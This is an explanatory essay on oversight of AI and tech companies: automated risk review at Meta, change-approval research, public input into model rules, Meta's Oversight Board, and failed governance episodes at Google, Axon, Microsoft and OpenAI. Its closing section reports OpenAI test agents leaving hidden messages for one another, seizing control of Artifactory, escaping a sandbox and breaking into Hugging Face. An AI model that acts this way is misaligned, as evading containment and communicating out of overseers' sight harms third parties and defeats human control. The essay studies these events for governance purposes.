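Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed it considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, called the coverage a mischaracterisation. He said in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He described a system that applies rules people wrote beforehand, such as when a product must delete user data, and refers anything the rules do not cover to a person.

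The two accounts are partly compatible. If people write the rules and software applies them, Sherman can say that people made the decisions, and a critic can say that nobody looked at the product. It matters more whether the system recognises a case its rules do not cover. A questionnaire can reveal a danger the product team has not noticed only if one of the questions happens to lead them to it.

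The campaigners Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI was unsuited to the task and that regulators and legislators should hold Meta accountable. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, reportedly told employees that the company was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process (The Week, *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, 2025). Meta had presented automation as a way to free experts for harder cases, but it used at least some of the savings to employ fewer of them.

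By March 2026, Meta had put AI at the centre of a broader risk review covering privacy, safety and security. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, wrote that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts check it for accuracy. The system fills in documents, finds relevant requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. Protti reported better outcomes but gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new process misses more problems than the old one did.

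Double-checking also takes time. If AI handled 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews and an expert spent ten minutes checking each decision, the checks would take 270 hours a month, or less than two people's full-time work. That is manageable, but ten minutes is only long enough to read the system's reasoning, not to investigate whether the questionnaire left something out. If 1% of the automated decisions were wrong, reviewers would have to catch about 16 bad ones each month.

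An automated reviewer can also repeat one mistake across every product. A hundred human reviewers are less likely to share a blind spot than a hundred copies of the same program. Product teams will learn which answers pass the automated review and can reuse them.

OpenAI has automated much of its monitoring in a similar way. Help Net Security describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces. The classifiers refer possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and any available reasoning. People could not read that much activity, so without automation it would realistically go unreviewed. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It will then need to know whether the models doing the checking share the weaknesses of those they check.

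### What software companies learned from approval boards

Software companies have more experience than AI developers with reviewing large numbers of changes. Many use a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves updates before customers receive them. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim found that companies requiring outside approval released software more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other companies' did. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all", according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023).

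DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reached a similar result in its 2019 State of DevOps Report. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence linking more formal outside review to fewer failed changes. Companies with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

Slow approval can create risk. If a team has to wait a month for permission, it saves up a month of changes and releases them together. A large release is harder to test, and when it fails, engineers have more possible causes to search through. DORA found support for this in its data, and warns that companies often respond to failures by adding more approvals, which makes releases larger still. Slow approval could similarly lead an AI developer to put more changes into each new model, so that reviewers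 learn less from the previous one.

Boards also rarely reject changes. High Scalability cites a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million software changes, in which boards approved more than 90% of major ones. At some firms they rejected none in 2019. Teams may fix their work before submitting it, so a high approval rate does not prove that a board is useless. But DORA points out that people far from a change may not understand its implications, and a board of such people would have little reason to reject it.

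DORA recommends that a colleague of the author check each change during development, while automated tests look for faults. Two people still approve the work, but the second is close enough to it to understand it. DORA would keep boards for coordinating teams and for business decisions that trade speed against risk. It also found that teams do better when they clearly understand the existing approval process, and a company can improve that understanding without removing any reviewers.

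These findings are correlations, and companies with unreliable software may be the ones that set up boards. They are also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a board prevents one catastrophe in every 10,000 changes and catches nothing else. The company's failure rate would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for a survey to detect, although preventing the catastrophe might be worth all the delay. Counting failures also gives a web page that loads slowly for an hour the same weight as a failure that kills people.

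DORA's advice relies on finding faults quickly and undoing them. An engineer can often restore yesterday's version of a website within minutes, but a developer cannot undo an attack that a model has helped carry out. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* notes that traditional change management was designed for large, infrequent changes, whose risks people had to assess beforehand. Companies that release software continuously reduce those risks by working in small steps. A new frontier model is still a large, infrequent change, and its developer cannot divide it into small parts that are each safe and testable.

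The evidence applies better to a developer's routine work. If OpenAI changes the tone of a model's answers and can switch back the same afternoon, a colleague's review and automated tests are probably enough. Sending that update to the Safety Advisory Group would add little protection and take up hours the group needs for the next model that may have crossed a threshold.

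## Wider participation and the speed of decisions

Nearly everyone who reviews a frontier model before its release works for the developer, sits on its board or has a contract with it. Members of the public have no part in the review, though a release could harm or help them. Participatory design tries to change this by letting people help decide how a company builds or governs the systems that affect them.

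A developer can include more people in its decisions in three ways. It can ask for their views and then decide by itself. It can let them help write rules, such as a list of principles for a model's behaviour, and then apply those rules without asking them again. Or it can give them a vote or veto on each decision, and then it has to wait for their answer.

### Surveys, rules and votes

A thousand people can fill in a half-hour survey on the same afternoon. This takes 500 hours of their time in total, but the company waits no longer than it would for ten people. If they met instead and each spoke for one minute, the meeting would last nearly 17 hours. If they all had to agree, and each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, fewer than one proposal in 20,000 would pass. People in a real meeting would persuade one another, which would improve the odds, but some would also hold out for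 a better offer, as students did in Miller and Vanberg's experiments.

A survey is fast because the participants don't have to settle their differences. The company's staff decide what to do about conflicting answers, so the company saves time by keeping the final decision.

Writing a rule together takes more work, but the company can spread that work over many later decisions. Suppose 1,000 people spend half an hour each, and staff need 300 hours to turn their answers into a rule. If the company applies the rule to 40 decisions, participation takes 20 hours per decision. Consulting the same people in the same way for every decision would take 800 hours each time.

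Voting on individual releases also requires people who know the details of each release. Most adults can say within a few minutes whether a chatbot should present both sides of a political argument. To judge the safeguards on a model that can break into computer systems, they would have to study evidence that could help attackers if it leaked. A developer could share that evidence with a handful of outsiders but could hardly share it with a thousand.

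### Public input into how models behave

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can help govern new technology, asked Americans to write a constitution for a chatbot. Anthropic uses "constitution" to mean a list of principles that a model learns to follow during training.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 adults used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed repetitive, offensive and irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

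The researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, the score was 0.57. The cutoff for inclusion in the constitution was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

This method protects the smaller group much as a veto would, but without bargaining. The researchers left out most statements on which the groups differed, which they could do because a constitution need not cover every question. A release committee has to decide on each model even when its members disagree.

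Each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes on average, so fewer people judged each one than the sample size suggests. That is enough to find broad agreement but gives only a rough estimate of support within each group.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, with no other differences between them. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were.

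The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so they could not show that particular principles had reduced the bias. The experiment had a modest effect on a product. Anthropic announced in March 2024 that it had taken a principle about disability rights from this work and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Participants also had less control than the phrase "public constitution" implies, because the organisations running the trial had to make several choices themselves, all of them reasonable. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion and chose how many ideas to keep by matching the length of Anthropic's own constitution. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data.

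OpenAI began similar experiments in the same year. It gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and in early 2024 it announced a team to build on their work. In a separate pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project, members of the American public ranked the risks that worried them most. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, OpenAI expected the ranking to inform its tests and its criteria for releasing models. This would have let the public influence many releases without voting on any of them.

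Meta relied more on discussion. It worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, on assemblies where members of the public discussed how to respond to false claims about climate change. In late 2023 it also ran a forum on generative AI with Stanford University, in which about 1,500 people in four countries talked in small groups and answered the same survey before and after. Because many small groups can meet at once, participants can have time to hear each other's reasons without the delay of one large meeting. But the groups do not have to reach a joint decision, and Meta decides what to do with the results.

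OpenAI's largest later effort concerned its Model Spec, the document that defines how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025 the company reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gave results from about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

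Turning the rankings into proposed changes was harder than collecting them, and OpenAI tried two methods. In one, a researcher read the responses and looked for patterns, which captured subtle points but would not work for a much larger survey. In the other, a model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. This method was easier to expand, but OpenAI conceded that people might find an automated process harder to understand and less legitimate.

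OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered dangers that someone judging a single conversation could easily miss, such as the use of a permissive rule to manipulate large numbers of people. This is a good reason to have a review, but the review also meant that the participants supplied evidence for a decision that OpenAI made. The company did not later ask them whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

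OpenAI announced the changes more than six months after it mentioned the pilots. Some of that time may have gone to other research, but ranking answers to 20 prompts takes far less than six months. A company that wants to consult more people quickly therefore has to speed up its own analysis and review as well as its survey.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback. But these trials mostly concerned how a chatbot should talk, and none gave the public a say over whether to release a particular model.

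### Experts and employees

OpenAI has also consulted small groups of specialists. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. They advise the company on how ChatGPT affects people's mental health, especially teenagers'. The council meets regularly with staff but has no vote, and the company says it remains responsible for its decisions.

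OpenAI had consulted many of these experts informally before it set up the council. While it was developing parental controls, they helped it decide which ones to build first, how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and what tone the messages should take. Such advice can improve a product without much delay, because a few people who know the subject can comment while engineers are still working. But if council members thought an entire product unsafe, they could only try to persuade OpenAI.

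Employees can try to influence a developer without any formal role. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff from several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

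Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. People who disagree about whether to slow down now can all support having the option, which may be one reason so many signed. Each person could also decide alone whether to sign, so adding signatories was as easy as adding respondents to a survey. Only the people who drafted the letter had to agree on its wording.

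The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their managers. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's reply that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hopes to contribute to the tools needed. Sam Altman had drawn a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face breach. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes the letter's effect hard to separate from that of the breach.

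TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies had signed another letter, urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Such letters take little of a company's time and can bring a concern to public attention within a day, but a company doesn't have to reply to them or delay a model's release while employees sign.

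### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has gone further by giving outsiders binding power over individual decisions. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Members include academics, media veterans and civil society figures. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to take their case, and Meta can also refer cases. The company must carry out each ruling unless doing so could violate the law, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024).

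The Board can take very few of these cases. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. Of the 65, 32 were standard decisions, which examine a case in depth, and two were expedited decisions for urgent situations. The other 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its decision on a post after the Board has selected the case. The prospect of outside review can thus lead a company to correct a mistake before the reviewers rule on it.

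The Oversight Board aims to decide standard cases within 90 days and expedited ones within 30, according to its *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024). In an early version of the Board's process chart, a committee selects the case, the public has two weeks to comment, five members make a decision and the full Board ratifies it. Those two weeks are less than a sixth of the 90 days, so removing public comment would not make the standard process fast.

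For urgent cases, the Board saves time by involving fewer people. It designed the expedited process to produce a ruling as soon as 48 hours after accepting a case. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* reported that a panel decides these cases instead of the whole Board, which had 23 members when it introduced the process. Silicon UK's *Meta Oversight Board Pledges Quicker Case Reviews* reported that the Board makes its fastest rulings without public consultation. Meta, not the user, refers cases to this process, and the Board's co-chairs accept or reject them.

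Meta's Oversight Board avoids an endless backlog because it can turn away more than 99.9% of appeals. It tries to help the users whose appeals it rejects by recommending changes to Meta's rules, and the company must respond publicly within 60 days. The Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025. Its annual report classes 74% of them favourably, but that figure includes work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. Published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations, or about 19%.

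Appeals Centre Europe, another outside body, hears many more cases but has less power over the result. It decides disputes between users and social media platforms under European law, but the platforms do not have to follow its decisions. Its eligible cases grew ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026. Where it could review the post in question, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). People choose which decisions to dispute, so this figure does not mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong.

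A body that can make 32 thorough decisions a year could review every major model from one AI developer and many of the smaller updates. Fitting the reviews into the release schedule would be harder, because a 90-day review would take up most of the roughly 110 days between major releases. If the review began only after launch, much as the Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions after they are made, customers would have the model while the outsiders deliberated. A 30-day limit would fit the schedule better, but the reviewers would need access to the evidence from the first day.

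The Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, but not about the policies behind them. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board criticised the company that April for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, but could not reverse the changes. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported that the Board acknowledged its frustrations after five years.

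The Oversight Board's work has still expanded. In Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) announced that the Board would for the first time review how the company disables whole accounts. The Board had also decided its first case about an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement.

However, the Board depends on Meta for money. Meta considered abandoning it in 2026, according to a Platformer report cited in Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. The company then added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. The money goes into a trust, so Meta can't withdraw it after an unwelcome ruling, but the company can still refuse to renew the funding. A developer that wanted outsiders to rule on its models would have to decide who pays them after the first few years.

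### Why AI companies rarely share decisions

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) asked why commercial AI laboratories make so little use of public participation. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people working in the industry and three outside experts. Most saw participation as a good thing, but few could describe projects they had run themselves. The method they mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, usually specialists.

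One obstacle to involving the public was that working with a community takes time before it produces anything useful, and most AI researchers have no training in it. No particular team had the job, and companies did not reward people who did it. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, so each had to start almost from nothing. Some interviewees worried about exploiting participants from disadvantaged groups, who might give up their time and see no benefit.

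General-purpose models make wider participation harder. A product team testing a feature can ask the people who would use it how it might help or harm them. But a model that can write essays, diagnose illnesses and repair software could affect almost anyone, in ways that neither the participants nor the company can list in advance. One interviewee recalled gathering members of the public to discuss AI's benefits and harms broadly, but the conversation lacked focus and the company saw little use in it.

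The interviewees were not a representative sample. Groves and colleagues sent 47 direct invitations, and many who accepted were already interested in the subject. This probably makes the scarcity of examples more telling, because people without that interest would be unlikely to know of more. But the interviews predate most of the trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so they do not show how common participation is now.

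The later trials do fit one of the study's findings, that companies give participants no decision-making power. In 1969 the urban planning scholar Sherry Arnstein ranked kinds of participation on a "ladder" by how much power they give citizens. Manipulation and other empty exercises are at the bottom, consultation is in the middle, and citizen control of decisions is at the top. The ladder is useful as a reminder to ask who decides, but it suggests that more control is always better. Many citizens might prefer to let experts they trust settle a dispute about a dangerous biological capability.

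Supporters of participation argue that outsiders know things a company's staff do not. The public's emphasis on disability in Anthropic's experiment and the advice OpenAI received on warning parents both support this. Supporters also argue that people are more likely to accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it. This depends on the chance being real, so a company that consults people and then ignores them may be less trusted than one that never consulted them.

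One interviewee's company had told them to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Critics call this participation washing. It takes as much time as a real consultation and can improve only the company's reputation. A developer could make the practice harder by publishing participants' answers before it decides, then explaining each point on which it disagreed.

Participants may also differ from the people a decision affects. OpenAI's 2025 survey required people to read English. In 2024, 58% of appeals to Meta's Oversight Board came from the United States, Canada and Europe, 7% from Central and South Asia and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. India has more Facebook users than any other country, so users there are less likely to appeal. Choosing participants at random can reduce this problem, but a small panel will always leave somebody out. A badly chosen panel can also start a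 new dispute, as Google's short-lived advisory council did in 2019.

### Whether early participation saves time

People who favour participation often argue that it saves time in the end, because a company that listens early has fewer mistakes to correct and fewer decisions to reverse. Whether it does depends on how long the consultation delays the work and how many problems it prevents.

Suppose a product has a 20% chance of needing a ten-week redesign, and a three-week consultation would halve that chance.

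| Consultation | Certain delay | Average delay from redesign | Average total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Three weeks before work begins | 3 weeks | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Three weeks alongside other work | 0 weeks | 1 week | 1 week |

The consultation saves time only if the company can keep working during it. If work has to stop, the consultation would have to reduce the chance of a redesign by more than 30 percentage points to save time, but that chance is only 20% to begin with. The consultation could still be worthwhile if the redesign would come too late to prevent serious harm.

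The trials at Anthropic and OpenAI tested whether public input changed a model or a set of rules. They did not compare how long a product took in total, including later corrections, with and without consultation. Huang and colleagues suggest that broad agreement on principles makes it less likely that some groups will reject them. This is plausible, but testing it would require tracking the rules long enough to see who objected and whether the company had to change them.

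The Oversight Board's work provides some evidence that outside advice can make a process faster. In a case about gang violence in Haiti, the Board criticised Meta's delays in handling reports from its Trusted Partners, a network of nonprofits and researchers who alert the company to dangerous posts. Meta resolved 69% of the network's cases within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later, even though the network was sending four times as much content. In its annual report, the Board presents this improvement as a response to its recommendation. Other changes at Meta during those two years may also have contributed, and the advice concerned a process already running, so the example provides little evidence about consulting people early.

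The American government has tested early bargaining more directly through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency tries to agree on a regulation with companies, campaigners and other interested parties before proposing it. Supporters expected this to prevent years of argument and litigation. In 1997 the legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared negotiated rules with ordinary ones and found that negotiation neither saved appreciable time nor reduced lawsuits. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the method, disputed how Coglianese had counted the cases and measured how long they took.

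In negotiated rulemaking, people with opposing interests try to reach agreement, so its record is more useful for predicting what would happen if outsiders had to approve a developer's rules than for predicting how much a survey would delay a decision. A developer that only wants advice can ask for it while a model is in training, when the answers can still change the safeguards and nobody is waiting to launch.

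## When oversight was bypassed, overruled or dissolved

A company can ask an overseer for advice early and still ignore it, and even an overseer with legal control may be unable to make anyone obey. Google, Axon, Microsoft and OpenAI have provided examples since 2014. Their overseers lacked information, authority, suitable members or time, and some lacked several of these.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

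When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board. The magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the companies had signed an agreement giving this board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) that DeepMind created. That control would begin only once such a system existed, which left open who would check everything DeepMind built before then.

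Google never published the members' names. According to later accounts, the board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Musk took part. A few months afterwards, he helped found OpenAI, which became one of DeepMind's main competitors. Few people outside Google knew enough about advanced AI to oversee it, and some of those who did planned to develop it themselves.

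DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would loosen Google's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused, and that DeepMind had told its staff that April. Instead, a council of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's founders mainly lacked the authority to make the company independent. Google owned it and covered its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019, so Google had to agree. Anthropic's founders still controlled their company when it set up its trust, whereas DeepMind was asking Google to give back control it had already bought. An independent DeepMind might not have been safer, since its founders would probably have helped choose the people who oversaw them.

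DeepMind had more success with a smaller body. In 2016 it appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals. The panel could question staff and publish its findings, and it lasted a little over two years. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health team, and this reorganisation ended the panel without anyone having to overrule it.

### Google's nine-day council

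On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who would meet four times that year to discuss issues such as face recognition. The council could advise Google but not block a product.

More than 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined his seat. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

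Google's council collapsed over its membership before anyone could test its authority. Google had wanted a range of political views, and a council without conservatives would have drawn complaints too. But Google had not agreed with its staff on which kinds of disagreement the council should include. Choosing the eight members privately was quick, but it only postponed that argument, which then took place in public, where compromise was harder. Because the council had no part in approving products, Google could end it without delaying any of them.

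### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board whose members could study planned products and publish their advice, though Axon did not have to follow it. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board objected publicly. Smith paused the project on 5 June, and the next day nine of the twelve members announced their resignations.

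The board lacked authority, and Axon's announcement also left it too little time. Its members had studied a small trial by trained police officers, but drones inside schools raised different questions, such as who would control them and whether they would watch children all day. A month might have been enough to examine those questions, but the company allowed only days, when many people wanted an immediate response to the shooting.

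Publicity gave the members some influence that their formal role did not. Axon stopped the project within three days of announcing it, although public criticism from outside the board may have mattered as much. Resigning made the members' objection hard to overlook, but they could only do it once, and it left Axon with fewer experienced critics to consult about its next product.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

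Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, with representatives from both companies, that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. The Google and Axon bodies had no such formal power.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with some users in India without first getting the safety board's approval. The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article was published, the company confirmed that it had, and that the board had approved the work only afterwards.

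OpenAI's directors also learned about the test late. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Sam Altman, an employee mentioned it to a director after a long board meeting at which nobody had brought it up. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three disputed features of GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of the features.

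The first failure was that the board did not know about the test, so it could not refuse it. Microsoft could evidently run the model without showing that anyone had approved it. OpenAI's later rule that research jobs using agents need an approved safety case addresses this weakness.

The test may have done little harm, because it was small and Bing showed users GPT-4's output only among other results. But if a team can skip the review and get the same approval a few weeks later, the company has little reason to ask beforehand.

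### November 2023 at OpenAI

In 2023, a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its members owed their duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive. The members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company: Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley.

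On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company that day. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

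The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events with the new board's support and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in removing Altman. The firm also found that his conduct had not required his removal, and it attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

The directors had the legal majority to decide who would run OpenAI, but they could not stop employees from leaving. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had rights to use much of its technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there. The directors would still have controlled OpenAI and some models, but would have had hardly anyone to develop new ones.

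Employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Once a few hundred people had signed the letter, even an employee who supported the board had reason to sign, because she could not rebuild the company alone and her shares would be worth little if everyone else left.

In Tsebelis's terms, the employees and Microsoft were veto players whom the company's legal documents did not mention. Neither could vote on Altman's dismissal, but the directors needed both to accept it for it to last. The directors had told almost nobody in advance, partly because they feared that Altman would rally support if he found out. This kept their decision cost low on Friday but postponed the bargaining until the weekend, when the other side had far more to offer.

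The directors might have done better if they had explained themselves. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, but the public announcement gave no examples. Employees deciding whether to sign had to weigh a detailed offer from Microsoft against a single vague accusation. However, a detailed accusation could have exposed the directors' sources or led to a lawsuit.

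Several problems contributed to the board's failure. It had received poor information for some time, and Toner later said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter. The board also had no authority over the people it depended on, and five days was too little time to win them over. The directors gave way, but in return Altman did not immediately regain his board seat and he accepted an investigation. The investigation ended the following March, and he rejoined the board.

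### OpenAI's changing safety teams

A safety team usually has no formal power over a release, but it produces much of the evidence overseers rely on. OpenAI has often reorganised its safety teams. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products.

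In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded a second team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for much more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time, saying he wanted to do research with fewer constraints on what he could publish. His reasons differed from Leike's, so departures alone are weak evidence that a company has stopped listening to its safety staff. But someone has to take over the work, and the earlier team's reasons for worrying about a particular danger can easily get lost.

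The largest dispute is over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that it had, and did not withdraw the report after OpenAI denied it. The newspaper dated the change to the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face, and described it as part of streamlining before a stock market listing. A spokesperson told Constantin that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

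Despite the denial, both accounts describe senior staff who are each responsible for one kind of danger, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Specialists inside existing teams may notice problems sooner, but someone must also consider dangers that span several subjects, such as a model that could use its hacking skills to obtain biological data. If Jain now has to combine the specialists' findings, the process depends more on how much time she has and what they tell her.

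### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could attack computer systems. The tests were meant to provide evidence for the reviews that OpenAI's safety framework required, mainly before release. OpenAI's technical report describes the tests as routine, and the model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A release review would therefore have happened too late, if it had happened at all.

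The test was also more dangerous than ordinary use, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do and relied on a sandbox to contain them. Agents inside the sandbox could download software through a service called Artifactory, and in May some began using it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors found | What OpenAI did |
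|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the messages were in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
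| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took that installation offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | No further sign recorded | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

The next day, agents got out through a different flaw in Artifactory. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert that on-call staff had investigated. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, 55 days after agents first used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

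The failure involved both how information was shared and who could make decisions. The team that noticed the messages in May had information that the leaders of incident response needed. In June, on-call staff could let a test continue even though it had already behaved in a way its designers did not expect. They may have had good reason to think the activity would stay inside the research network, but the decision should have gone to someone who also knew about the unauthorised internet access in May and could have connected the two signs.

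The restart on 7 July had a similar weakness. Engineers fixed the faults they had found, which is sensible when software breaks by accident, but these agents had been looking for faults and could look for more. The people approving the restart needed to ask why the agents were attacking the service as well as how they had succeeded. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

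OpenAI's senior overseers became more involved after the attack. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was overseeing the investigation. The company regularly briefed the committee on new restrictions and how much they slowed research. It also promised to review the findings with both the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. This involvement helped the SSC judge the repairs, but its power to halt a release had offered no protection against a test.

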